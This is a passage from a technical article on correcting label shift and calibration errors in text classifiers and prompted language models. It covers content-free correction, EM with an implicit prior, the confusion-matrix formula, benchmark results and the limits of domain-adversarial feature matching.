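The method also assumes that "N/A" is not evidence for any class. Suppose a prompted model has the same log-odds as the earlier sentiment classifier, 2s + 2.20, so it favours "positive" as if nine reviews in ten were positive. A neutral input has a score s of 0, and the model gives it a 90% probability of being positive. Dividing each class's probability by its probability for this input moves the threshold to 0 and raises accuracy on balanced reviews from 72.1% to 84.1%. But if "N/A" has a score of −0.5, like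 a mildly negative review, its probability of being positive is only 77%. The division then removes only part of the bias, and accuracy reaches 81.2%. Fei and colleagues saw an error in this direction with GPT-J, where correcting with "N/A" on sentiment tasks produced a systematic bias towards the positive class.

An empty input such as "N/A" cannot be used to measure a label bias that comes from the vocabulary of the texts. On three tweet datasets, content-free correction lowered GPT-J's average macro F1 from 56.0 to 30.9 when the prompt had no examples. Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with 20 strings of random words from the unlabelled tweets, each as long as an average tweet, and divided the model's output for each tweet by its average output for these strings. This raised macro F1 to 65.9. The random-word correction still scored higher than the content-free one when the prompt had 8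 or 16 examples.

Sampling random words from the target data can distort the correction under label shift. If hateful tweets became much more common, more of the sampled words would come from them. The measured lean towards "hate" would probably grow, and the correction would then remove some of the real increase from the model's predictions.

Long label names can cause a more complete failure. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets without examples in the prompt. Content-free correction lowered average macro F1 from 30.6 to 5.7. After correction, macro F1 was 10.0 on news stories in four classes and 1.0 on encyclopedia text in 14 classes, which are the scores a model gets by giving every text the same label when the classes are equally common. The probability of a long name is the product of the probabilities of its parts and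 can be tiny for an empty input, so dividing by it may make the model choose that label every time. A correction that also accounts for the length of the names reached an average macro F1 of 46.7.

### Adjusting the average prediction

A company with unlabelled texts can measure the lean on those instead. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, average the model's predictions over N unlabelled texts:

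m(y) = (1/N) Σ p(y|xᵢ)

They then replace this average with the class proportions q(y) they expect:

corrected p(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × q(y) / m(y)

Content-free correction is the special case in which the "unlabelled texts" are the empty inputs and q(y) is the same for every class.

One division does not usually make the new average equal q(y). In the sentiment example, the average prediction on balanced reviews is 73.6%. Dividing once moves the threshold from −1.10 to −0.59, and accuracy reaches 80.2%. Estienne and colleagues therefore also tested an iterative version, which adjusts the offsets until

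(1/N) Σ corrected p(y|xᵢ) = q(y)

This moves the threshold to 0 in the example and recovers the full 84.1%. Offsets fitted by log loss on labelled data meet the same condition, so a company that knows its class proportions can fit the offsets without labelling any texts.

The experiments tested GPT-2 XL on film reviews, questions, news and encyclopedia entries. The single division and the iterative version had similar error rates. With as few as 10 unlabelled texts, the method improved on the original model on three of the four datasets. With 600, it consistently beat content-free correction. Fitting a scale factor and offsets on labelled texts worked better still, especially for the quality of the probabilities.

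When the class proportions are unknown, Estienne and colleagues assume that all classes are equally common. This assumption suited three of their datasets, where the classes were balanced or nearly so. In the question dataset, each class made up between 2% and 28% of the questions, and estimated proportions worked better once there were enough labelled examples to estimate them.

Assuming equal classes can reduce accuracy. Suppose that 90% of the reviews in the sentiment example are positive. The model's bias towards positive predictions helps here, and it is 93.0% accurate without correction. Forcing its average prediction down to 50% would reduce accuracy to about 60%. Estienne and colleagues did not change the class proportions of their datasets, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice.

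### EM with an implicit prior

EM prior correction estimates the target proportions instead of assuming them, but it needs a source prior. Iqbal and colleagues use the implicit prior, which is the model's average prediction on unlabelled source texts. They add 0.001 to each class's average and rescale, so no class has a prior of zero. EM then runs on the unlabelled target texts as it would for a trained classifier.

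All of these corrections multiply each posterior by an assumed target share and divide by a measure of the model's lean:

| Correction | Divides by | Target proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free | Output on "N/A" or similar | Equal |
| Random words | Average output on random words from the texts | Equal |
| Prior adaptation | Average prediction on unlabelled texts | Equal, or supplied by the user |
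| EM with the implicit prior | Average prediction on source texts | Estimated from target texts |

Without label shift, EM's estimate stays close to the implicit prior because that prior matches the average prediction. If the average prediction differs from that prior, EM treats the difference as label shift.

EM is not guaranteed to find the true proportions this way. Its likelihood requires each posterior to be correct for the source, but the implicit prior matches the posteriors only on average. Suppose the source reviews in the sentiment example are balanced, so the implicit prior is 73.6% positive. On a new batch that is also balanced, EM estimates that 73.6% of reviews are positive instead of 50%, and accuracy stays at 72.1%. If only 10% of the new reviews are positive, EM estimates about 35%. This is still far too high, but it is closer to the true proportion than 73.6%, and accuracy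 rises from 51.3% to about 78%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 93.0%.

EM can give a wrong estimate even when the implicit prior equals the true source proportions. The earlier classifier that assigned 70% confidence to every prediction, although it was right 84.1% of the time, has an implicit prior of exactly 50% on a balanced source. On a target that is 80% positive, EM would still estimate 100% positive.

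Iqbal and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in a simulation with 150 classes. They defined the distance between two sets of class proportions as half the sum of the absolute differences. The source proportions were 0.355 away from the target ones on average. EM reduced the distance to 0.069 with calibrated posteriors and to 0.093 with underconfident ones. Underconfidence made the estimates worse, but they were still much better than assuming no shift.

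Using the true source proportions instead of the implicit prior can reduce accuracy. In the sentiment example, EM would start from 50% positive on balanced reviews, but the model's average prediction is 73.6% positive. EM would treat the model's bias as an increase in positive reviews and reweight the posteriors accordingly, which would raise the average further. The estimate would settle at about 91% positive, and accuracy would fall from 72.1% to about 55%.

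Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, assume that all source classes were equally common. Their method classifies a stream of images by matching them to class descriptions. It mixes the EM estimate with a preset distribution and gives the estimate more weight as more images arrive. They report consistent gains across 14 image datasets. The assumption may not be safe for a text model that strongly favors one class, because starting from equal source proportions made EM fail in the sentiment example.

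### Jev and other models that choose among options

In October 2026, Iqbal and colleagues tested the implicit prior on the commercial model Jev and on two open models that also return a probability for each option, Tev1-4B (built on Qwen3.5-4B) and Nimble-9B (built on Qwen3.5-9B). They compared these with both Qwen base models and two trained classifiers, DeBERTa-v3-large and a logistic regression on word counts.

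Three of the five datasets cover financial news sentiment, hate speech and question types, and the other two contain requests to digital assistants. The assistant datasets have 64 and 150 intents, but each model was given only the 18 to 22 intents in the group that contained the correct one. The shifts were the Dirichlet draws centred on the source prior.

Calibration changed little under moderate shift (alpha = 1). Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) changed by between −1.0 and +1.4 points, compared with samples resampled the same way without a shift. At alpha = 0.1, Jev's ECE rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points and DeBERTa's by 0.1 to 1.0. Prompting did not clearly cause this difference, since the logistic regression's calibration worsened more than Jev's on two datasets. Jev's miscalibration without a shift was a larger problem, with an ECE of 0.095 on financial sentiment and 0.279 on hate speech.

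The table shows Jev's average ECE over 200 moderate shifts. The last column uses labelled validation data with the source proportions.

| Dataset | No correction | EM, implicit prior | EM, true source prior | True target proportions | BCTS, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
| Question types | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
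| 64 intents | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| 150 intents | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

On the 50 target priors the researchers fixed in advance, EM with the implicit prior lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. The effects on the other three datasets were not significant after correction for multiple testing. Averaged over 2,000 priors, the reductions were 1.7 and 2.0 points, so the benefit does not depend on the fixed set. Without shift, EM raised ECE on these two datasets by only 0.1 and 0.4 points, which indicates that the gains came from correcting the shift.

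These gains are small compared with those from using labeled data. On hate speech, EM alone reduced ECE only from 0.271 to 0.254, whereas bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) followed by EM reduced it to 0.071. Reweighting with the true target proportions still left ECE at 0.183, so most of the error was in the posteriors and better estimates of the proportions would not have removed it.

On financial sentiment and hate speech, starting EM from the true source prior made ECE worse than no correction for Jev, both open models and both base models. The models' implicit priors on these datasets were far from the true class proportions. Neutral news made up 59.5% of the financial validation data, but its share in the implicit prior was 41.0% for Jev and 22.7% for Nimble-9B. On hate speech, the three option-choosing models had an implicit prior of 44% to 58% for the "hate" class, compared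 with a true share of 30.9%.

Further training a model to choose among options does not reliably remove such a bias toward certain labels. Nimble-9B, which is its base model plus a small set of added weights, was better calibrated than the base model on both assistant datasets. But it scored 12.0 macro F1 points lower on financial sentiment, mainly because it labelled more neutral sentences positive.

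Content-free correction lowered every prompted model's macro F1 by 7.6 to 27.0 points on financial sentiment and hate speech. Jev lost the most, but its result is not a fair test of the method because Jev gives some options a probability of exactly zero. The open models lost up to 19.4 points. On the other datasets the correction was mostly harmless, and on the 64 intents it gave some models a slightly lower ECE under shift than EM did. Zeros are a problem for EM too, because reweighting cannot raise them. Jev gave the right label a probability of zero for 0.4% to 7% of texts, depending on the dataset.

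The study also examined the common practice of accepting the most confident 80% of predictions and sending the rest to a person. For Jev on financial sentiment, the error rate among accepted predictions rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on average under moderate shift. Some individual shifts raised this rate much more, by up to 22 percentage points for Jev on hate speech. A team that relies on a fixed threshold should therefore check it on labelled target texts.

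The study also measured how many labeled examples a trained model needed to overtake Jev on macro F1 when there was no label shift. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 on hate speech, but on the 150 intents it was not clearly ahead even with all 14,939 examples. Qwen3.5-4B with task-specific training needed at most 2,500 on any dataset, though it only just passed Jev on the 150 intents.

The main shift results concern calibration and threshold risk, so they don't show how many wrong labels EM would correct. The shifts were simulated without changing the texts in each class, and the right answer was always among the options. When a simple classifier chose the group of intents offered as options, it picked the wrong group for 6% to 7% of requests. The prompted models were still 70% to 84% confident on average on those requests, though every option was wrong.

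### When the average looks right

Teams also use prompted models to estimate how common a class is, and the estimate can be correct on one dataset even when the model mislabels many texts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets hateful, which matched the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors cancelled out only because of the class proportions in that dataset. If the true share fell to 10% and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets hateful.

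False positives matter most when a class is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other content. If 0.1% of content violates the rules, the model flags about 0.19% of all content, nearly double the true share.

The same errors affect a team that uses a language model's labels to evaluate another classifier. Suppose the language model has the same recall (90%) and false-positive rate (5%) as the earlier moderation filter. If 10% of patients are ill, a third of those it labels ill are healthy, compared with about 11% if 30% of patients are ill. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found that at 10% prevalence, such labels could make a diagnostic model's estimated recall wrong by as much as 37 percentage points.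 The estimates were much more stable at 30%.

The confusion matrix formula corrects a biased share without calibrated probabilities or an implicit prior. For Zephyr's 28%, it gives (0.284 − 0.239) / (0.684 − 0.239), or 10%. The team must measure the error rates with the same prompt it uses in deployment, because new wording or examples can change the rates. It also needs a random sample within each class to measure them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that rates from a convenient validation set can be wrong if, for example, widely viewed posts are harder to label.

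## When the texts within each class change too

The corrections that work from unlabelled texts all assume that p(x|y) stays the same, which is rarely exactly true. *RLSbench* gives the example of COVID-19, where the share of patients who tested positive rose and fell, as in label shift. Treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus itself changed over the same period, so the patients within each class changed too.

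### An unnoticed rise in the false-positive rate

The sentiment classifier described earlier was trained on reviews that were 90% positive and is now used on a product where half are positive. If the new product's negative reviews are also milder, so that their average score rises from −1 to −0.74, the classifier labels 64% of them positive, up from 54%, and the company doesn't notice because it has no labels for these reviews.

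The classifier labels 81.1% of the reviews positive. If the company puts this count into the confusion-matrix formula with the old error rates, it gets

(0.811 − 0.539) / (0.982 − 0.539) = 61%

The estimate is 11 points too high. In general, a rise in the false-positive rate leads to an error of

(1 − true share) × rise in false-positive rate / (recall − old false-positive rate)

More reviews don't reduce this error. EM prior correction does better here, at 56%, because it uses every score and most of the milder reviews still score lower than positive ones.

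The predicted labels suffer less than the estimate does:

| Positive share used for reweighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% (no correction) | 67.1% |
| 61% (confusion matrix) | 79.3% |
| 56% (EM) | 80.0% |
| 50% (the true share) | 80.6% |

No threshold could do better than 80.8%, so even the worse estimate recovers most of the lost accuracy. The error would be tolerable for a company that only wants better labels, but not for one that publishes the positive share.

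In other cases the correction makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose the reviews are still 90% positive, but satisfied customers write with much less enthusiasm, and recall for positive reviews falls from 98.2% to 93%. The classifier labels fewer reviews positive, so the formula gives a positive share of 79%. Reweighting with that figure lowers accuracy from 88.3% to 83.1%.

### Why unlabelled texts cannot settle the question

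The distribution of target texts is a sum over the classes:

q(x) = Σ q(y) q(x|y)

Unlabelled texts reveal only q(x), the sum of q(y)q(x|y) over the classes. If both q(y) and q(x|y) are free to change, many combinations of them give the same q(x). Chen, Zaharia and Zou point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that even if the inputs look exactly as before, their labels could be anything.

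A small change to the sentiment example shows this. Suppose the critics don't become milder, but 23% turn sarcastic and write reviews that the classifier scores just like positive ones. The false-positive rate is again 64%, but this time the scores have exactly the same distribution as in a target where 61% of reviews are positive and nobody is sarcastic. The confusion matrix would give 61% at any threshold, and EM would also give 61%, so their agreement would be misleading.

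### Checks for a change within the classes

Some changes in the texts within each class can be detected from the classifier's scores. Under label shift, the target's score distribution must be a mixture of the source score distributions for each class. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes HDy, a method that uses this property. HDy makes one histogram of the classifier's probabilities for positive validation texts and another for negative ones, then finds the mixture of the two closest to the target's histogram. If even that mixture clearly differs from the target's histogram, the texts within the classes have probably changed.

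With the milder critics, for example, EM's mixture implies that about 7% of reviews score below −2, but only about 5% do. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, that gap is more than twice its standard error. Comparing thresholds works too. The confusion matrix gives 61% at the original threshold and 55% at a threshold of 0, a difference with a standard error of about 2.5 points if the error rates are known exactly.

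Neither check would detect the sarcastic critics, because their reviews fit the mixture perfectly. The checks can therefore provide strong evidence against label shift when the fit is bad, but only weak evidence for it when the fit is good.

A small labelled sample from the target works in both cases. If the company labelled 200 random reviews, it would find a positive share of about 50%, which is hard to reconcile with 61%. It could also use these labels to see which class has changed, though less clearly. About 100 of the reviews would be negative, so the measured false-positive rate would have a standard error of 5 points, and the company could miss a rise of 10 points. It would need about 185 negative reviews for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

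If recall for each class is the same as on the source data but the EM estimate disagrees with the labels, poor calibration is a more likely cause than changed texts. If recall has changed for one class, the company should measure the error rates again on target labels or, if it has enough of those labels, refit the final layer.

### How well the corrections hold up in practice

The "relaxed label shift" in *RLSbench* lets the class proportions change freely but limits the change within each class:

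D( p(x|y), q(x|y) ) ≤ ε for every class y

Here D is a measure of distance between distributions, and ε is small. The researchers took 14 datasets of images, tables and text that already came in several versions, such as satellite photographs from different years, which gave 56 pairs of source and target. They did not measure ε for these data, but assumed that the versions differed only moderately. They then resampled the target classes at five levels of severity, including no added shift, with two draws at each level, which made 560 pairs in total.

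The benchmark covers 13 methods, most of them for domain adaptation, which means adapting a classifier with unlabelled target data. These methods often beat an ordinary classifier when the proportions changed little, but tended to fall below it when they changed a lot. The researchers' remedy has two steps:

1. **Resampling.** During training, balance the source classes using their labels, and balance the target using the labels that the current classifier predicts.
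2. **Reweighting.** After training, estimate the target proportions and reweight the classifier's probabilities.

Resampling should let a method adapt to the changed inputs without interference from the changed proportions. Reweighting then puts the right proportions back.

The only text dataset is CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. The source and target comments come from different articles. The table shows accuracy averaged over all levels of severity.

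| Training method | No correction | Reweighting | Resampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 86.8% | 89.1% | – | – |
| DANN (matches features) | 86.6% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| CDANN (a variant of DANN) | 86.9% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| PseudoLabel (trains on its own predictions) | 87.4% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 88.6% |

Reweighting raised accuracy by about 2 points for every method. Adding resampling brought no further gain and lowered PseudoLabel's accuracy by 0.7 points. An ordinary classifier with reweighting came within 0.2 points of the best result, so the unlabelled comments were much more useful for estimating the class proportions than for training.

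CivilComments is a fairly easy test, though. Comments on different articles probably differ little within each class, and one of the three targets is a held-out part of the source, where label shift holds exactly. The result supports reweighting when the wording changes slightly, but it is weak evidence for larger changes, such as from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

Over 11 image datasets, reweighting an ordinary classifier left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.0% compared with 68.9%. But it lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.3 points on three datasets where the kind of picture changes, for example from photographs to sketches or from computer-generated images to real ones. This drop would be expected if the change in the images distorted the estimated class proportions. The accuracy of FixMatch, the best image method, rose from 73.4% to 74.1% with both steps.

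The size of the shift also mattered, as it did for the tweets. Simply averaging the classifier's predictions tended to estimate the proportions best when they barely changed and worst under severe shifts.

### Why matching features across domains can backfire

DANN, CDANN and similar popular methods train a network to produce features with the same distribution in the source and the target. If a review's features don't indicate whether it is about a book or a blender, a classifier trained on book reviews should also work on blender reviews. This goes wrong when the class proportions differ between the source and the target.

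Write z for the features, and suppose for now that label shift holds. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, then

p(pos) p(z|pos) + p(neg) p(z|neg) = q(pos) p(z|pos) + q(neg) p(z|neg)

The shares of the two classes sum to 1 on each side, so this rearranges to

[p(pos) − q(pos)] × [p(z|pos) − p(z|neg)] = 0

If the positive share has changed, the first bracket is not zero, so the second must be zero. The features then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, so they contain no information about sentiment. Peng and Zhang (2020) prove this in *Weighed Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Analysis*.

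When p(x|y) changes too, the conclusion is weaker. Peng and Zhang show that features cannot both match across domains and separate the classes completely. If the features match, a classifier that uses them labels the same share of reviews positive in both domains. If the true shares are 50% and 25%, that share must be wrong in at least one domain, and the two error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points.

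In practice, these methods encourage similar features without forcing an exact match, so the damage is only partial. Peng and Zhang measured it on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, using all 12 pairings of one category as source and another as target. The source had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while the target had three negative reviews for every positive one. A classifier trained only on source labels averaged 82.7% accuracy. They compared it with DANN, which trains the features to make a second network worse at predicting the domain, and with CMD, which matches averages and other summary statistics of the features across domains.

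| | CMD | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Match features as usual | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Weight the source classes before matching | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Also reweight the final classifier | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Same, with the true class weights | 84.5% | 84.0% |

Ordinary matching was worse than no adaptation on all 12 pairs. Weighting the classes so that the source proportions resembled the target's removed most of the harm. In a separate test, Peng and Zhang drew source and target from the same product category, so only the proportions differed. Accuracy generally fell as they put more weight on matching, which links the harm to the class proportions rather than the change of product.

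It is less clear whether weighted matching is worth the effort. Its best result was 1.7 points above the classifier with no adaptation, but Peng and Zhang did not test reweighting without matching. On CivilComments, reweighting alone did about as well as any other method. The effects were also much smaller with three sentiment classes, where accuracy was 59.5% without adaptation, 59.0% with CMD and 60.5% with the full weighted version of CMD.

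Many published results for these methods come from tests with balanced target classes. In *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification*, He, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested how much the results depend on this balance. They used three sentiment classes, trained on balanced source labels and tested on balanced target reviews, but varied the unlabelled reviews used for adaptation. One unlabelled set was balanced, and the other kept Amazon's natural proportions, with 74% to 80% positive reviews.

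| Method | Balanced unlabelled reviews | Natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Feature matching (MMD) | 54.8% | 52.2% |
| He and colleagues' method | 60.2% | 55.9% |

When the unlabelled reviews had their natural class proportions, feature matching lost nearly all of its advantage. The method proposed by He and colleagues, which also learns from its predictions on the unlabelled reviews, lost about half of its advantage. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the proportions, because in the balanced setting the methods were trained on the test reviews themselves, without their labels. Even so, a company's unlabelled reviews will seldom be balanced, so the second column is the better guide to what it can expect.

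### Calibration, proportions and accuracy are one problem

A company with unlabelled target data may want calibrated probabilities, the class proportions or the classifier's accuracy on that data. Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect method for any one of these would also provide the other two.

Suppose someone could tell the company how accurate the classifier is on any set of reviews. In the example with milder critics, the classifier labels 81.1% of reviews positive and is right about 60.5% of them. It is right about 95.3% of the rest, so 4.7% of those are really positive. The positive share is therefore

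0.811 × 60.5% + 0.189 × 4.7% = 50%

Averaging calibrated probabilities gives the class proportions. A method that estimates proportions can also produce calibrated probabilities, by estimating the positive share of each group of texts that have the same score. A calibration method can be used to estimate accuracy by calibrating the texts labelled positive and those labelled negative separately, then averaging the probability that each label is right.

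None of the three tasks can therefore be done reliably from unlabelled texts alone. A method that always predicted accuracy correctly from such texts would also reveal the true share of positive reviews among the sarcastic ones, which is impossible without labels. Any method that predicts accuracy from unlabelled texts needs an assumption about what has stayed the same.

Moreo's experiments show how much the choice of assumption matters. For label shift, he used four kinds of classifier on ten tabular datasets and drew test samples whose share of positives ranged from 0% to 100%. For covariate shift, he fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on one of three review collections (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp) and gradually replaced its test reviews with reviews from another. All three collections are balanced, so the class proportions stayed the same apart from sampling noise.

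Under label shift, EM gave some of the best-calibrated probabilities. Of 16 methods, EM after bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) had the best average rank (5.5), followed by plain EM (5.7) and DMCal (5.8), a new method based on HDy. LaSCal, which uses unlabelled target data to recalibrate, came next at 7.1. Running LaSCal before EM ranked 7.8, worse than either alone. Moreo suggests this is likely because EM needs posteriors calibrated for the source, while LaSCal calibrates them for the target.

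All versions of EM did comparatively badly when the shift was between review collections. EM treats any change in the texts as a change in class proportions, so it corrected for a shift in proportions that had not happened. Plain Platt scaling on source labels did better than the four specialised calibration methods used as references, two of which were designed for covariate shift.

The ranking of methods for estimating class proportions nearly reversed between label shift and a move from one review collection to another. Averaging the probabilities from TransCal, a calibration method for covariate shift, ranked first between review collections but last of 13 methods under label shift. The confusion-matrix method and EM did well under label shift, but between review collections they did worse than counting predicted labels.

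The design of the tests partly explains the reversal. The true share in the review samples was always close to 50%, as in training, so a method did well if its estimates stayed near 50%. Always answering 50% would have had an average error of only about 2.5 points. The two halves of the study also differed in the kinds of data and classifiers they used, not only in the type of shift. Neither half shows which method is best for a company whose texts and proportions both change.

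### Proportions that change differently by subgroup

One practical way to relax the assumption of a fixed p(x|y) is to assume it is fixed only within each subgroup, such as a product category or the website a comment came from, and to let the class proportions change by different amounts in each.

Suppose the source has equal numbers of book and electronics reviews, both 90% positive. In the target, book reviews are still 90% positive, but a faulty batch has reduced the positive share of electronics reviews to 10%. Half of all target reviews are positive. The wording of positive and negative reviews within each category has not changed, but the label shift assumption fails for the reviews as a whole because electronics now account for 90% of the negative reviews instead of half. If the classifier's false-positive rate is 60% for books and 48% for electronics, its overall false-positive rate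 falls from 54% to 49%, and the confusion-matrix formula gives a positive share of 45% instead of 50%.

The company can avoid this by correcting each subgroup g separately:

q(y|x, g) ∝ p(y|x, g) × q(y|g) / p(y|g)

Reweighting each category separately also improves the labels. Suppose the scores within each class have the same distribution in both categories, and the overall estimate of 50% is correct. Reweighting all reviews to 50% gives 84.1% accuracy in each category, while reweighting books to 90% and electronics to 10% gives 93.0% in each.

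Correcting each subgroup separately makes the estimates noisier. If the company splits 1,000 target reviews across ten categories, the standard error of an EM estimate near 50% rises from 2.1 points to about 6.6. Separate corrections therefore make sense for a few large subgroups, or where the class proportions have clearly diverged.

Sometimes a team doesn't know which subgroups matter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose an assumption for this case, called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together in any way, but the distribution of all the other features, given those few and the label, stays the same:

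q(other features | shifted features, y) = p(other features | shifted features, y)

Label shift is the special case with no shifted features. In the review example, the product category is the one shifted feature.

Under this assumption, unlabelled data can be enough to recover the new proportions, even if the shifted features are unknown. The unshifted features must differ enough between classes that no class looks like a mixture of the rest, a condition that resembles the one for inverting a confusion matrix. The number of shifted features must also be small, because the evidence has to come from the unshifted ones.

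SEES, a method by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and that make the weighted source data resemble the target. They tested it on COVID-19 records with equal numbers of older and younger people. They raised the share testing positive from 40% of each group in the source to 80% of older people and 50% of younger people in the target. The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 points between source and target. SEES estimated this difference at 16.7 points, black-box shift estimation at 26.3 and a method that assumes covariate shift at 1.6.

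They also tested the methods on real changes between US states or between years. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in estimating the change in accuracy. SEES has separate versions for continuous and discrete features.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Black-box shift estimation | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
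| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES is more flexible than black-box shift estimation, but it did slightly worse when only the class proportions changed, and its error often grew as more features shifted.

All of these tests used tabular data. For text, the natural candidates for shifted features are facts recorded alongside each text, such as its product category, language or website. Individual words are less promising because when critics become milder, for example, they change many words at once, so the shift is no longer sparse.
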